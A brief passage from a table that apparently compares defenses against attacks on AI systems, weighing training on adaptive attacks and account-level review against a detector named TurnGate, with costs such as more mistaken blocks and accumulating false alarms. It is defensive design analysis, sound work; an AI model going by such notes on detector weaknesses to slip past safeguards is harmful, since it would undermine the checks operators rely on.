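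| Training on adaptive attacks | Same as TurnGate | More mistaken blocks as the detector becomes stricter |
| Separate checks with account-level review | None for the combination | False alarms add up; the operator keeps more data |
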